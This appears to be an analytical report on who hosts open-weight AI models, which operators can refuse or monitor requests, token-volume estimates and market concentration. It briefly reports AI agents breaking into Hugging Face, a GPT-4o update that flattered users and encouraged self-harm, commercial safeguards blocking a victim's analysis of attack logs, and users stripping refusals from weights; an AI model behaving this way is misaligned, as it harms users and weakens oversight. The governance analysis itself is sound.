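# Who runs open-weight AI models: how concentrated hosting is and how much use is out of its reach

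## What is an open-weight host, and which uses can it reach?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The weights are billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what the model has learned. Inference means running a trained model on new input. Text models read and write tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word, and companies that sell inference count and price usage in tokens.

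*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that developers of open-weight models usually keep the training data and training pipeline private, so "open source" is the wrong name for most of these models. Running a model requires its weights, but not the training data or pipeline. Developers usually publish the weights on a model hub, a site for downloads, and *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes Hugging Face as the de facto repository.

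Running a large model takes expensive machines and some skill, so a market has grown up to do it for users. A host is a company that runs an open-weight model on machines it owns or rents and sells access to it, normally through an API, which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) divides this market into creators, which train models; inference providers, which operate the machines that run them; and aggregators, more often called routers, which put one interface in front of many providers. An inference provider that serves an open-weight model is a host. One company can fill several of these roles.

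### Why a developer cannot take weights back

A developer that keeps its weights private runs the model itself or through partners under contract. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer monitor and rate-limit usage, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses these powers over that copy. Whoever has the copy can retrain it, remove its refusals, shrink it for cheaper hardware and pass the result on without telling the developer.

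*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it published that model's weights in August 2025. OpenAI could stop offering the files, but it could not change or delete copies that others had already downloaded.

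Hubs such as GitHub and Hugging Face can help a little by taking a model down, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts a significant barrier in front of many casual wrongdoers. A removal stops new downloads from that site but does not affect copies people already have. Similarly, a developer can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anybody install it.

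A developer has the firmest control over a model before publishing its weights. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings in 2026, then broadened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after the safety evaluations. After publication, a developer has to rely mostly on documents. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) divides these into three layers: model cards that inform, acceptable-use policies that set norms, and licences with legal force. A licence may give the developer grounds for a lawsuit, but it does not let the developer read or stop prompts. Tse and colleagues add that use restrictions do not reliably survive when someone uploads a modified version to a hub.

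### One request, seven routes

Suppose a security analyst at a small firm wants an open-weight model to read a server log and judge whether somebody has broken in. The log contains fragments of attack code, so a cautious filter might refuse it. The model, unlike many, is small enough to run on a good laptop. The analyst can send the same prompt to the same model by seven routes, and the route determines which companies can read or refuse the prompt.

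The analyst might go to the company that trained the model, since developers of open-weight models often sell access through their own API. The developer then receives the log and can run filters over it, refuse the request and close the account. It has the same power over this request as the developer of a closed model. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts.

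The second possible host is a large cloud's managed service. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell inference this way. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on Hugging Face for download and on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry at the same time. Akamai, a smaller cloud company, says that customers of its service call an API while Akamai manages the processors, the serving software and the scaling. The cloud therefore receives the log of requests and can refuse them, while the model's developer doesn't see the log. Anthropic also sells its closed Claude models through several clouds, but Demirer and colleagues note that a creator selling this way still controls the terms of access. With open weights, the cloud sets those terms alone, within the licence. Its rules can also be stricter than the developer's, and *Beyond Training* (2026) argues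 that customers can neither configure nor appeal the rules a platform adds.

Specialised hosts such as Together AI, Fireworks and DeepInfra mainly serve open-weight models and compete on price and speed. They too must receive the log to run the model on it. In *Security event* (2026), Together AI told customers of a security incident involving a subset of the prompts they had sent in June and July. The notice concerns its serverless service, in which customers share machines they don't have to manage.

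A router adds another company between the user and the model. The analyst sends the log to OpenRouter, the leading router, which forwards it to one of the hosts that offer the model, choosing by price, speed or availability. Both companies receive the prompt, and either could refuse it. OpenRouter screens requests in transit for child sexual abuse material, even when the sender has required that nobody store them. Each host sets its own retention policy, and users can exclude hosts whose policies don't suit them. Users normally buy credits from OpenRouter, so the analyst's account is with the router. A host can refuse the log but usually has no analyst account to close, and the router may have another host that offers the same model.

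The analyst can also rent a server with a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computation) by the hour, copy the weights onto it and run the model there. The log then sits on the rental firm's hardware, but the firm operates no service that reads it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that such firms have, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. That is probably enough to tell training from inference and to add up the computing consumed, but anything finer requires access to the customer's code and data. The firm therefore cannot refuse a particular log. It can cut the analyst off altogether if it finds a reason to, though it may well not know which model is running. The paper's proposal concerns workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and one rented server falls far below that.

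When a firm runs a model on its own server, only the firm can log or refuse its employees' prompts. Governments value this control. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, the US government can run gpt-oss on classified networks cut off from the internet, without a relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate.

Finally, the analyst can use their own laptop with Ollama, a program that downloads open-weight models and runs them locally, or a similar program such as llama.cpp or LM Studio. The log can then stay on the machine. The analyst can also switch off any safety filter the developer shipped alongside the weights, as Casper and colleagues observe of any safeguard outside the model. *Beyond Training* describes local use as having "no shared monitoring substrate at all". It also leaves no central record, which is why Nagle and Yue call complete measurement of open-model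 use nearly impossible.

The analyst's problem has a real precedent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team gave the attack logs to leading models behind commercial APIs, but safeguards blocked the requests because the logs held exploit code and malicious commands. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that the team then did the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. The safeguards worked as intended but blocked the victim of the attack, which could still do the analysis because a capable model with published weights was available.

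### Three grades of reach

An operator has request-level reach if it handles each request and so can refuse it. It has account-level reach if it can close a customer's account but does not handle the requests. Use is out of reach when no outside operator handles the requests or supplies the machine they run on.

| Route | Who handles the prompt | Who could refuse it | Who could only close an account | Grade |
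|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Any firm renting machines to the developer | Request-level |
| Large cloud's managed service | Cloud | Cloud | Nobody | Request-level |
| Specialised host | Host | Host | Any firm renting machines to the host | Request-level |
| Router in front of hosts | Router and host | Either | Any firm renting machines to either | Request-level |
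| Rented GPU server | Customer | Customer only | Rental firm | Account-level |
| Company's own server | Company | Company only | Nobody | Out of reach |
| Laptop with Ollama | User | User only | Nobody | Out of reach |

Each grade applies to a service rather than a whole company, because one company can sell services of different grades. Together AI offers serverless inference, where it handles every prompt, and also rents out clusters of GPUs, where the customer handles the prompts. A customer who dislikes a refusal can therefore move from request-level to account-level reach without changing supplier, and a list of a company's customers doesn't show how much of their use the company could refuse. Some products are harder to grade. Akamai will reserve processors for a single customer, but the requests still arrive at an API that Akamai operates, so its reach stays at request level. Together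 AI will also run a container, a packaged program that the customer supplies. If the customer's own software answers the requests, this looks more like a rented server.

Request-level reach is the power to refuse a request, but hosts differ in how much data they keep from earlier ones. Many customers ask for zero data retention, which OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* defines as a provider's promise not to store the customer's data for any period. A host that stores nothing can still inspect each prompt as it passes, but it has much more trouble noticing a pattern across prompts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction on its own, although some serious risks become visible only across several. OpenAI is previewing a system to close that gap. It was writing about its own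 frontier models, but any host that keeps no data can likewise reject a plainly dangerous request and still miss a dangerous project that arrives in harmless pieces.

### Why attention turns to the hosts

In 2026 much of the debate about restraint in AI concerned promises by developers. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow frontier development, and lawyers began to examine "pacing agreements", which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* defines as coordinated commitments among frontier laboratories. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text is weak, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt certain controls, but that nothing in it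 is legally binding.

Stronger wording would not solve the problem for open weights. If the six signatories had promised never to deploy a model for some purpose, the promise would cover only the services they run. A host abroad, or an analyst with a laptop, already has the files and could still run the model for that purpose. Google is a partial exception, because it operates a large cloud as well as training models. Amazon and Microsoft, whose clouds also host open-weight models, did not sign.

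Tse and colleagues conclude that once a model's weights are open, checking customers' identities and monitoring usage fall to distribution platforms and downstream deployers, which they call the main remaining levers. Governments have long regulated through intermediaries. Heim and colleagues cite airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and deny boarding after certain violations, and banks, which must keep records and block illicit transfers. Their proposal excludes companies that sell ready-to-use models, though they say the same measures could help there. Hosts are in some ways better placed to apply these measures than the rental firms Heim and colleagues studied, because hosts handle the requests themselves.

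But an air passenger who fails a check cannot easily fly by other means, whereas the analyst, if refused by Together AI, can try DeepInfra, then rent a GPU, then run the model on a laptop. At the later steps, fewer companies can notice the use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the general version of this objection, that closing access to open-weight models, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are less visible and harder to govern. The objection's force depends on how many people would make the move. If most would, a host that refuses prevents little of the use and can no longer see it. The refusal works if few people would move because the model is too large for their machines or too much trouble to set up.

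Hosts' leverage depends on how few of them there are and how easily users can leave. Any company with servers can offer a published model, which makes leaving easier, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes competition among hosts pushing prices toward the cost of computing. Routers make switching hosts easier still. The main obstacle to leaving is model size. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve, so users can run a small model themselves far more easily than one near the frontier.

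## How much open-weight traffic can outside data see?

Nobody publishes a count of all the tokens that open-weight models process. Researchers work from the usage data of two routers, OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway, and from the totals that a few hosts announce for themselves. The router data is detailed but covers a fairly small amount of traffic, while each host gives one large number with little information about what it includes.

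### OpenRouter's own study

The fullest account is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analyses over 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter. Three of the five authors work at OpenRouter and two at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter.

OpenRouter logs metadata for every request: the time, the model, the host that ran it, and the number of tokens in the prompt and in the answer. The study had no access to the text itself. It added up prompt and answer tokens for each week, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025, and counted a model as open if its weights were publicly available. Reasoning tokens, which some models write to work through a problem before answering, count as answer tokens.

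By late 2025, open-weight models accounted for about a third of all tokens. Over the whole period, open models from Chinese developers averaged 13.0% of weekly tokens and those from everywhere else 13.7%. The Chinese share started as low as 1.2% and neared 30% in some weeks. Models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek processed 14.4 trillion tokens over the period, more than twice as many as second-place Qwen, from Alibaba. The gains outlasted the weeks in which new models came out, which the paper interprets as a sign of real production use.

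Nagle and Yue studied the same platform from May to September 2025 and found a lower average, 20.7%. The weekly share ranged between 15% and 30%, which explains some of the difference, and the two teams may also have classified models differently. The open-weight share is uncertain by several percentage points even for one router in one year.

There is less evidence about what people use open models for. OpenRouter ran a classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and answers, from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. By this measure, roleplay made up about 52% of open-model tokens and programming 15–20%. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that roleplay users choose open models partly because content filters restrict these models less. If so, roleplay users are more likely than others to leave a host that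 starts refusing requests.

The authors acknowledge that their OpenRouter data excludes enterprise usage, locally hosted models and closed internal systems, which makes it hard to accept their description of OpenRouter as "a representative lens" on how people use language models. They also warn that people most often self-host small models, so the falling share of small models on OpenRouter may not mean people use them less.

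### Open models pass closed ones in 2026

*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, June 2026) put open-weight models at 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in the latest week, counting only tokens that the dataset assigns to a named open or closed model. Tunguz also finds that token use surges after a cluster of new releases, as developers test the models, and then settles at a higher level than before. A single week can therefore include a good deal of testing.

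In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, measured the same change by estimating how many of the router's tokens went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillion) | Closed models of the four US labs (trillion) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
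| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The other 77% in July is an upper limit on the open-weight share, because it includes closed models from smaller developers. It fits reasonably well with Tunguz's 69%. The four labs' tokens nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, while everyone else's grew about sixteenfold. Most of the open-weight gain is therefore additional volume, though we can't tell from the totals whether any given customer moved work from a closed model to an open one.

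Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts OpenRouter's traffic at about 250 trillion tokens a month, or 8.3 trillion a day. Taboga's figure for July gives the same daily rate. The agreement supports the arithmetic, but the two estimates may not be independent, because both could come from the rankings OpenRouter publishes.

### What Vercel counts as open

Vercel runs a second router, AI Gateway, which connects production applications to AI models, and publishes a monthly index of its traffic. According to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), open-weight models processed 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June, on just under 4% of spending. The next edition, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), puts their July share at 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending.

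Vercel sorts the traffic by provider and counts as open-weight only what goes to four developers that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI. This excludes OpenAI's gpt-oss and Qwen, and apparently also DeepSeek models running at independent hosts such as Fireworks. Vercel calls the method conservative, which is accurate for an estimate of all open-weight traffic on the gateway. The definition is a bigger problem for the question of who hosts open models, because the 29% and the 36% leave out the independent hosts.

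The method can also overcount open-weight use. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and Vercel credits it with much of July's rise in open-weight spending. But according to Taboga, Moonshot had only scheduled the weights for publication at launch, so K3 was in effect a closed model until they were out.

Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), which credits Vercel's data, gives a much higher share of 62% on August 22. It also gives 28.4% for June 24 and about half for the two months between those dates. The two-month figure is hard to reconcile with Vercel's 36% for July. The 62% was a record, so even if every day in August had matched it, August's daily traffic would have had to be roughly twice July's to bring the two-month average up to half. That is possible, since volume grew 59% in July alone, but it is more likely that the daily series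 counts every open-weight model, whoever serves it. Vercel already counts that way for a separate statistic, that roughly one in eight of its enterprise customers runs an open-weight model in production. Until Vercel's definitions are clear, the 62% should not be treated as part of the same series as the 11%, 29% and 36%.

The gateway's shares also change quickly. Google's fell from nearly 40% of tokens in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. Vercel attributes the reversal mainly to consumer-facing work such as personal assistants. A few large applications changing their default model could cause shifts this large, so the changes are weak evidence of what companies in general are doing.

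### Is OpenRouter 1% of the market?

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter accounts for just under 1% of the total market for language-model inference, based on its share of three 2025 totals from outside sources.

| Outside total | Period | Total | Amount on OpenRouter | OpenRouter's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's disclosed tokens | May–June | 1,460 trillion tokens | 6.2 trillion tokens | 0.43% |
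| OpenAI's estimated API revenue | May–June | $0.3 billion | $1 million | 0.30% |
| Menlo Ventures' estimate of spending | January–June | $8.6 billion | $91 million | 1.06% |

Their "just under 1%" is close to the highest of the three. They prefer the Menlo Ventures estimate because it comes from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies and covers API spending specifically. The OpenAI row depends on the assumption that 20% of the company's revenue came from its API. Google's row has a similar weakness, since a company's total can include tokens from its own products.

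The $91 million figure for January to June looks too high. Nagle and Yue observed about $49 million of spending over 14 weeks in the summer of 2025 and scaled it up to $182 million a year. The $91 million is exactly half of that, which assumes steady traffic through the year, but the router's traffic was growing fast. They project Menlo's estimate to a market of $35.1 billion for all of 2025, of which $182 million is about 0.5%. A fraction between 0.3% and 0.5% is probably closer to the truth for 2025.

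None of these comparisons gives OpenRouter's share of open-weight hosting. Two concern closed-model companies, and the third measures spending, most of which goes to closed models. Nagle and Yue expect OpenRouter's users to favor open models, because they chose a platform built for trying alternatives and can switch models easily. OpenRouter's data also leave out people who run open models themselves and security-minded companies that contract directly with closed-model developers. On balance, Nagle and Yue think their data overstate the popularity of open models. If they are right, OpenRouter handles a larger fraction of open-weight traffic than of the market as a whole.

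The estimate is also dated. Sacra puts OpenRouter's annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026, from a fee of about 5% on customer spending. This implies that customers spend about $2.8 billion a year through the router, roughly fifteen times the 2025 figure. The market has grown a great deal too, and nobody seems to have redone the comparison.

### The hosts' own totals

Constellation Research relays claims from two hosting companies that suggest routers handle comparatively little traffic. Fireworks says it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day, and Together AI says its API traffic has passed 400 trillion tokens a month. The article, published on August 24, 2026, doesn't date the claims or explain how the companies count tokens. The table converts the available volumes to tokens a day, assuming a 30-day month.

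| Traffic | Period | Published volume | Trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Relayed August 2026 | Over 40 trillion a day | Over 40 |
| Together AI | Relayed August 2026 | Over 400 trillion a month | Over 13 |
| OpenRouter, all models | Week of July 20, 2026 | 58 trillion a week | 8.3 |
| OpenRouter, without the four US labs' closed models | Week of July 20, 2026 | 44.8 trillion a week | 6.4 |
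| Vercel's gateway, all models | June and July 2026 | "Tens of trillions" a month | Under 3.3 |
| Google, all disclosed tokens | May–June 2025 | 1,460 trillion in two months | 24 |

If the claims are right, Fireworks alone handles about five times as many tokens as all of OpenRouter, and Together AI about one and a half times as many. For scale, Google's total from a year earlier was already about three times OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026.

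The hosts' numbers are marketing claims, and one of them is hard to believe. Together AI reportedly grew from roughly 30 billion to 400 trillion tokens a month in nine months, a rise of more than 13,000 times. At a dollar per million tokens, 30 billion tokens would have earned about $30,000 a month, which is implausibly little for an established host. The starting figure is probably a slip for 30 trillion or covers only one service.

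The end figures are roughly consistent with revenue. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Fireworks and Together AI have each passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. Dividing $1 billion by a year's tokens gives about 21 cents per million tokens for Together AI and 7 cents for Fireworks. Nagle and Yue found that open models on OpenRouter averaged 23 cents per million in the summer of 2025. Together AI's figure is close to that, although the company also rents out GPUs, so only part of its revenue comes from inference. Fireworks' figure is low, but possible if much of its traffic runs on very cheap models or consists of repeated input that it bills at a discount. This check makes a hundredfold error unlikely, but it can't rule out an error of two or three times.

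Fireworks also says that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models it has specialised on customers' own data. A company would normally call its specialised model directly at the host, since nobody else needs it. Nagle and Yue exclude fine-tuned models from their study because these fall outside the standardised market they examine. The largest pool of hosted open-weight traffic with a published figure therefore consists mostly of models that router data barely cover, and conclusions about router users, such as their preference for roleplay, may not apply to it.

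The large clouds publish even less. According to Activant Capital, Amazon's cloud processed more tokens between January and March 2026 than in all previous years combined. This claim can't be converted into tokens a day without a starting number. It also doesn't separate open models from closed ones, and Amazon sells both.

### Why tokens, requests and spending disagree

If open models process a fraction *s* of all tokens at an average price *p*, and closed models process the rest at an average price *q*, the open share of spending is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*). Nagle and Yue found that open models processed about 21% of tokens, at an average price of $0.23 per million, compared with $1.86 for closed models. With these figures, the formula gives open models about 3% of spending. Nagle and Yue's direct estimate is 4.2%, a little higher because it includes output tokens, while the two prices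 cover only input tokens. At these prices, open models would need to process 89% of all tokens to account for half of spending.

The open-weight share of spending can also rise because customers choose more expensive open models. On Vercel's gateway, that share more than doubled in July, while the open-weight share of tokens rose by only a quarter. This happened because customers took up Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Vercel values all traffic at list prices, and Nagle and Yue use the lowest price any host advertises, so neither set of figures reflects what customers with negotiated contracts pay.

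A model's share of requests can differ from its share of tokens because some requests are far longer than others. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, the average request on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 input tokens to over 6,000, while answers grew from about 150 tokens to 400. About 94% of the tokens in an average request are therefore sent by the user or an application. Programming requests often exceed 20,000 input tokens, so a single one can use as many tokens as a long chat session. On Vercel's gateway, Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. A customer who switched from the older model could considerably raise the open-weight share of tokens without sending more requests.

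Much of this input is repeated, because an AI agent usually resends the task's whole history to the model at each step. Sending a 20,000-token history 20 times adds up to 400,000 input tokens, but only 20,000 tokens of distinct text. Hosts often cache the processed form of the repeated part and charge much less for it. Aubakirova and colleagues report that caching pushes the prices customers pay below list prices, but they define volume as all prompt and answer tokens and state no deduction for cached ones. Constellation's article doesn't state whether Fireworks or Together AI counts cached tokens. Two hosts doing the same work could report very different totals if only one of them counts cached tokens.

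Models also differ in how much text they generate for the same task, so a wordier model gets a larger share of tokens for the same amount of use. Taboga notes that Kimi K3 generated about 130 million output tokens on a standard set of evaluations, against a median of about 63 million for other models.

Free offers distort the open-weight share in either direction. Free closed models make it look smaller than it would be at ordinary prices, and free open models make it look larger. xAI gave away one of its models for a time, so Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of one comparison of programming traffic. They also saw the mix of tasks sent to xAI's models change abruptly in late November 2025, when some consumer applications began to offer one of them for free. Some hosts evidently list free open models too, since Nagle and Yue had to specify the lowest non-zero price.

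Counts of requests and customers would be more useful than token counts for judging what a host could refuse. But the public figures are almost all in tokens, and because of the biases above, a share of tokens could be quite different from the corresponding share of requests or customers.

### Which figures can be added

When OpenRouter forwards a request to a host, both count the tokens, so adding a router's volume to a host's can count the same token twice. Counting each token only where the model ran avoids this.

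By that rule, the Fireworks and Together AI totals add up to about 53 trillion tokens a day, as long as both companies count in roughly the same way. OpenRouter's traffic can't be added in full, because some of its 6.4 trillion possibly open-weight tokens a day ran at these two hosts. The rest ran elsewhere, so the combined total is between 53 and 60 trillion. The missing clouds, the other specialised hosts and most of the developers' own APIs could add far more than the 7 trillion in doubt.

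By the same numbers, OpenRouter handles at most 12% of hosted open-weight tokens, if the two hosts' claims hold and their traffic is nearly all open-weight. Counting the hosts missing from the sum would lower that share. The 12% ceiling is still well above the 1% or less that Nagle and Yue found for OpenRouter's share of the whole market, which fits with its users leaning towards open models.

Overlap is easier to determine for Vercel's open-weight volume, which counts only tokens sent to four developers' own APIs. These tokens do not overlap with Fireworks' or Together AI's volumes, and they add at most 1.2 trillion a day (36% of less than 100 trillion a month). They would overlap with totals published by DeepSeek or the other three developers. Vercel's and OpenRouter's volumes can also be added together to estimate router traffic, if few requests pass through both.

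Percentages from different sources cannot be added or averaged. OpenRouter's 69% and Vercel's 29%, both from about June 2026, use different definitions of open, and averaging them would also require knowing the size of each router. Dividing OpenRouter's 8.3 trillion daily tokens by 1% would not give the world's total, because the 1% is a share of spending from 2025.

Adding the money OpenRouter collects to hosts' revenue counts most of that money twice. OpenRouter keeps a fee of about 5% and passes the rest of each customer's payment to the host, so only the fee should be added.

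## How concentrated are the companies that host open-weight models?

Many companies host open-weight models, and how concentrated the market looks depends on which traffic is measured. On OpenRouter, the four largest hosts of open-weight models carried a little over 40% of the tokens in late summer 2026, and the largest carried less than a fifth. Fireworks claims the largest volume of any host with a published total, but it ranked 28th among open-model hosts on OpenRouter in August. In China, three clouds processed 93% of the tokens sold through public clouds in the first half of 2025, although that count includes closed models.

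### The four-firm share and the HHI

The four-firm share adds up the market shares of the four largest companies. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, squares every company's share and adds the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first company's share written as a fraction, s₂ the second's, and so on. A monopoly scores 1, and a market of many small companies scores close to 0. Squaring the shares gives large companies more weight.

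Suppose five hosts have 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of a market. The four-firm share is 90%, and the HHI is 0.16 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.265. In a second market, one host has 75% and five others have 5% each. The four-firm share is again 90%, but the HHI is 0.575. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is 3.8 in the first market and 1.7 in the second. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines, a market with an HHI above 0.18 is highly concentrated.

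Both measures depend on how the market is defined. Someone who needs a particular model can switch only among the hosts that offer it, so a host's share of that model's traffic can matter more than its share of all traffic.

### How many hosts there are

Demirer and colleagues counted every inference provider that had ever appeared on OpenRouter. The total rose from 27 in November 2024 to 39 by February 2025, 48 by April and 90 by December, and they attribute the growth mainly to companies entering to serve open models. The count is cumulative, so it doesn't fall when a host leaves. OpenRouter's *Providers* (2026) listed only 67 at the start of May 2026, and a copy from mid-September listed 87. All of these figures include sellers of closed models, such as OpenAI.

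The number of hosts per model is more uneven. Between November 7 and December 6, 2025, 137 open models on OpenRouter had a single host and 32 had two, while 14 had ten or more. Users of those 137 models could not change hosts on OpenRouter without changing models. These counts don't account for how much each model is used, though, and the 14 probably include several of the most used.

Even when a model has many hosts, they can differ widely in speed, so an application that needs quick answers may have only a few to choose from. For each open model with more than two hosts, Demirer and colleagues compared every host's speed with the slowest host's. About 29% of hosts generated text at no more than one and a half times the slowest host's speed, while 14% were more than five times as fast.

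Li, He and colleagues (2026) make this point more formally for a Chinese market in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*. They work at QingCheng.AI, the company behind AI Ping, a service that compares hosts and routes requests to them, so they have a commercial interest in showing that routing is worthwhile. They used sampled request logs from October to December 2025, listed prices, continuous speed measurements and tests of whether each host's API behaved as advertised. They call a host feasible for a request if it supports the request's protocol, accepts an input of that length and is available at the time. Only feasible hosts compete for the request, even if the catalogue lists others.

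AI Ping listed 29 hosts, of which 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. DeepSeek-V3/R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each had 23 hosts. Wide availability did not guarantee use. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen family, had a fair number of hosts but little traffic.

Li and colleagues also report an HHI of 0.202 for concentration among 16 groups of models, not among hosts, counted by requests. The largest group had 32% of requests and the top five had 87.4%. Host concentration also depends on how each model's requests divide among its hosts. A host's overall share is the sum of *w* × *h* across the models, where *w* is a model's share of all requests and *h* is the fraction of that model's requests that the host serves. The study gives *w* but not *h*. An HHI of 0.202 for models is compatible with a host HHI of 0.034, if the 29 hosts had split every model equally, or of 1, if one host had served everything.

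### Who carries the tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter publishes a running count of the tokens each host has processed. *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), from the cloud-cost software company Vantage, shows that 82 of 103 listed providers had some use for August 26, totaling about 18.4 trillion tokens. According to Vantage's *Methodology*, these counts come straight from OpenRouter's public pages, so the two companies' figures are not independent evidence.

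Many of those tokens went to closed models. To get closer to open-weight hosting, this calculation excludes OpenAI, xAI, two services that sell Anthropic's models and two that belong to Google. It also excludes Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, which sell both kinds of model, and an entry called Stealth. Stealth processed 4 trillion tokens that day and appears to cover unreleased models whose developers hide their names during trials, a practice that Demirer and colleagues describe.

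The 73 remaining hosts processed 10.4 trillion tokens. Xiaomi processed 15.4%, Tencent 9.9%, Nvidia 9.4% and DeepSeek 8.4%, which together make 43%. The HHI was 0.068, equivalent to about 15 hosts of equal size. Of the 73 hosts, 54 processed less than 1% each and about a tenth of the tokens together.

Removing whole companies is crude, since Alibaba, for example, sells closed models as well as open ones, and the excluded clouds host some open models. Adding Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds back in full lowers the four-firm share only to 42%. The result changes more if Stealth's hidden model was open-weight, with the four-firm share rising to 53% and the HHI to 0.11.

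The same calculation on OpenRouter's own lists gives figures for longer periods:

| Period | Four largest hosts | Four-firm share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month to about May 1, 2026 | Xiaomi, Alibaba, MiniMax, Novita | 57% | 0.11 |
| August 26, 2026 | Xiaomi, Tencent, Nvidia, DeepSeek | 43% | 0.07 |
| Month to about September 17, 2026 | Tencent, Xiaomi, Nvidia, Novita | 41% | 0.07 |

None of these is highly concentrated under the merger guidelines. But the leaders change quickly, so figures from a single day can be very misleading. According to Vantage, Tencent had 12.5% of all OpenRouter tokens, open and closed, on November 27, down 34.1 percentage points in a week. It must have had about 47% a week earlier, which alone makes the HHI at least 0.22. By November 27 the HHI was about 0.06. Vantage doesn't explain the fall, but the end of a promotion or one large application switching models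 could have caused it. Xiaomi, the largest host in May and on August 26, was no longer among the top fifteen on November 27.

Most of the leading hosts are developers selling their own models. Roughly 60% of the 10.4 trillion tokens in August ran at companies that train models. These companies tend to list few models. In September, Tencent listed five, and Xiaomi and DeepSeek listed two each. DeepInfra, an independent host, listed 103 but processed about a fifth as many tokens over the month as Tencent. Among the independent hosts alone, Novita, GMICloud, DeepInfra and SiliconFlow processed about half the tokens on August 26, and the HHI was about 0.085. The size of a host's catalogue is a poor guide to its use. According to Maheshwari's *The Inference Market Map*, Featherless hosts more than 30,000 open models, yet in May it had one model listed on OpenRouter and processed about 90,000 tokens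 there in a day, about as much text as one short novel.

Token shares also give free models the same weight as paid ones. Vantage estimates that Nvidia billed nothing for the nearly one trillion tokens it processed on August 26. Among the same 73 hosts, DeepSeek, SiliconFlow, Z.AI and Together AI have the largest estimated billings, with 37% of the total between them. The HHI by billings is 0.06, so the market looks about as dispersed as it does by tokens, but different companies lead it.

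### One model at a time

Concentration is different for a single popular model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on several hosts on November 27, and Vantage's pages for DeepSeek, DeepInfra, DigitalOcean, Novita and Parasail list their counts for it. The price in the table is the average customers paid per million input tokens, after discounts for repeated text.

| Host | Tokens that day (billion) | Share among the five | Average input price paid |
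|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6,140 | 69.3% | $0.0049 |
| DeepInfra | 2,270 | 25.6% | $0.0077 |
| DigitalOcean | 247.9 | 2.8% | $0.0126 |
| Novita | 120.7 | 1.4% | $0.0146 |
| Parasail | 83.3 | 0.9% | $0.0295 |

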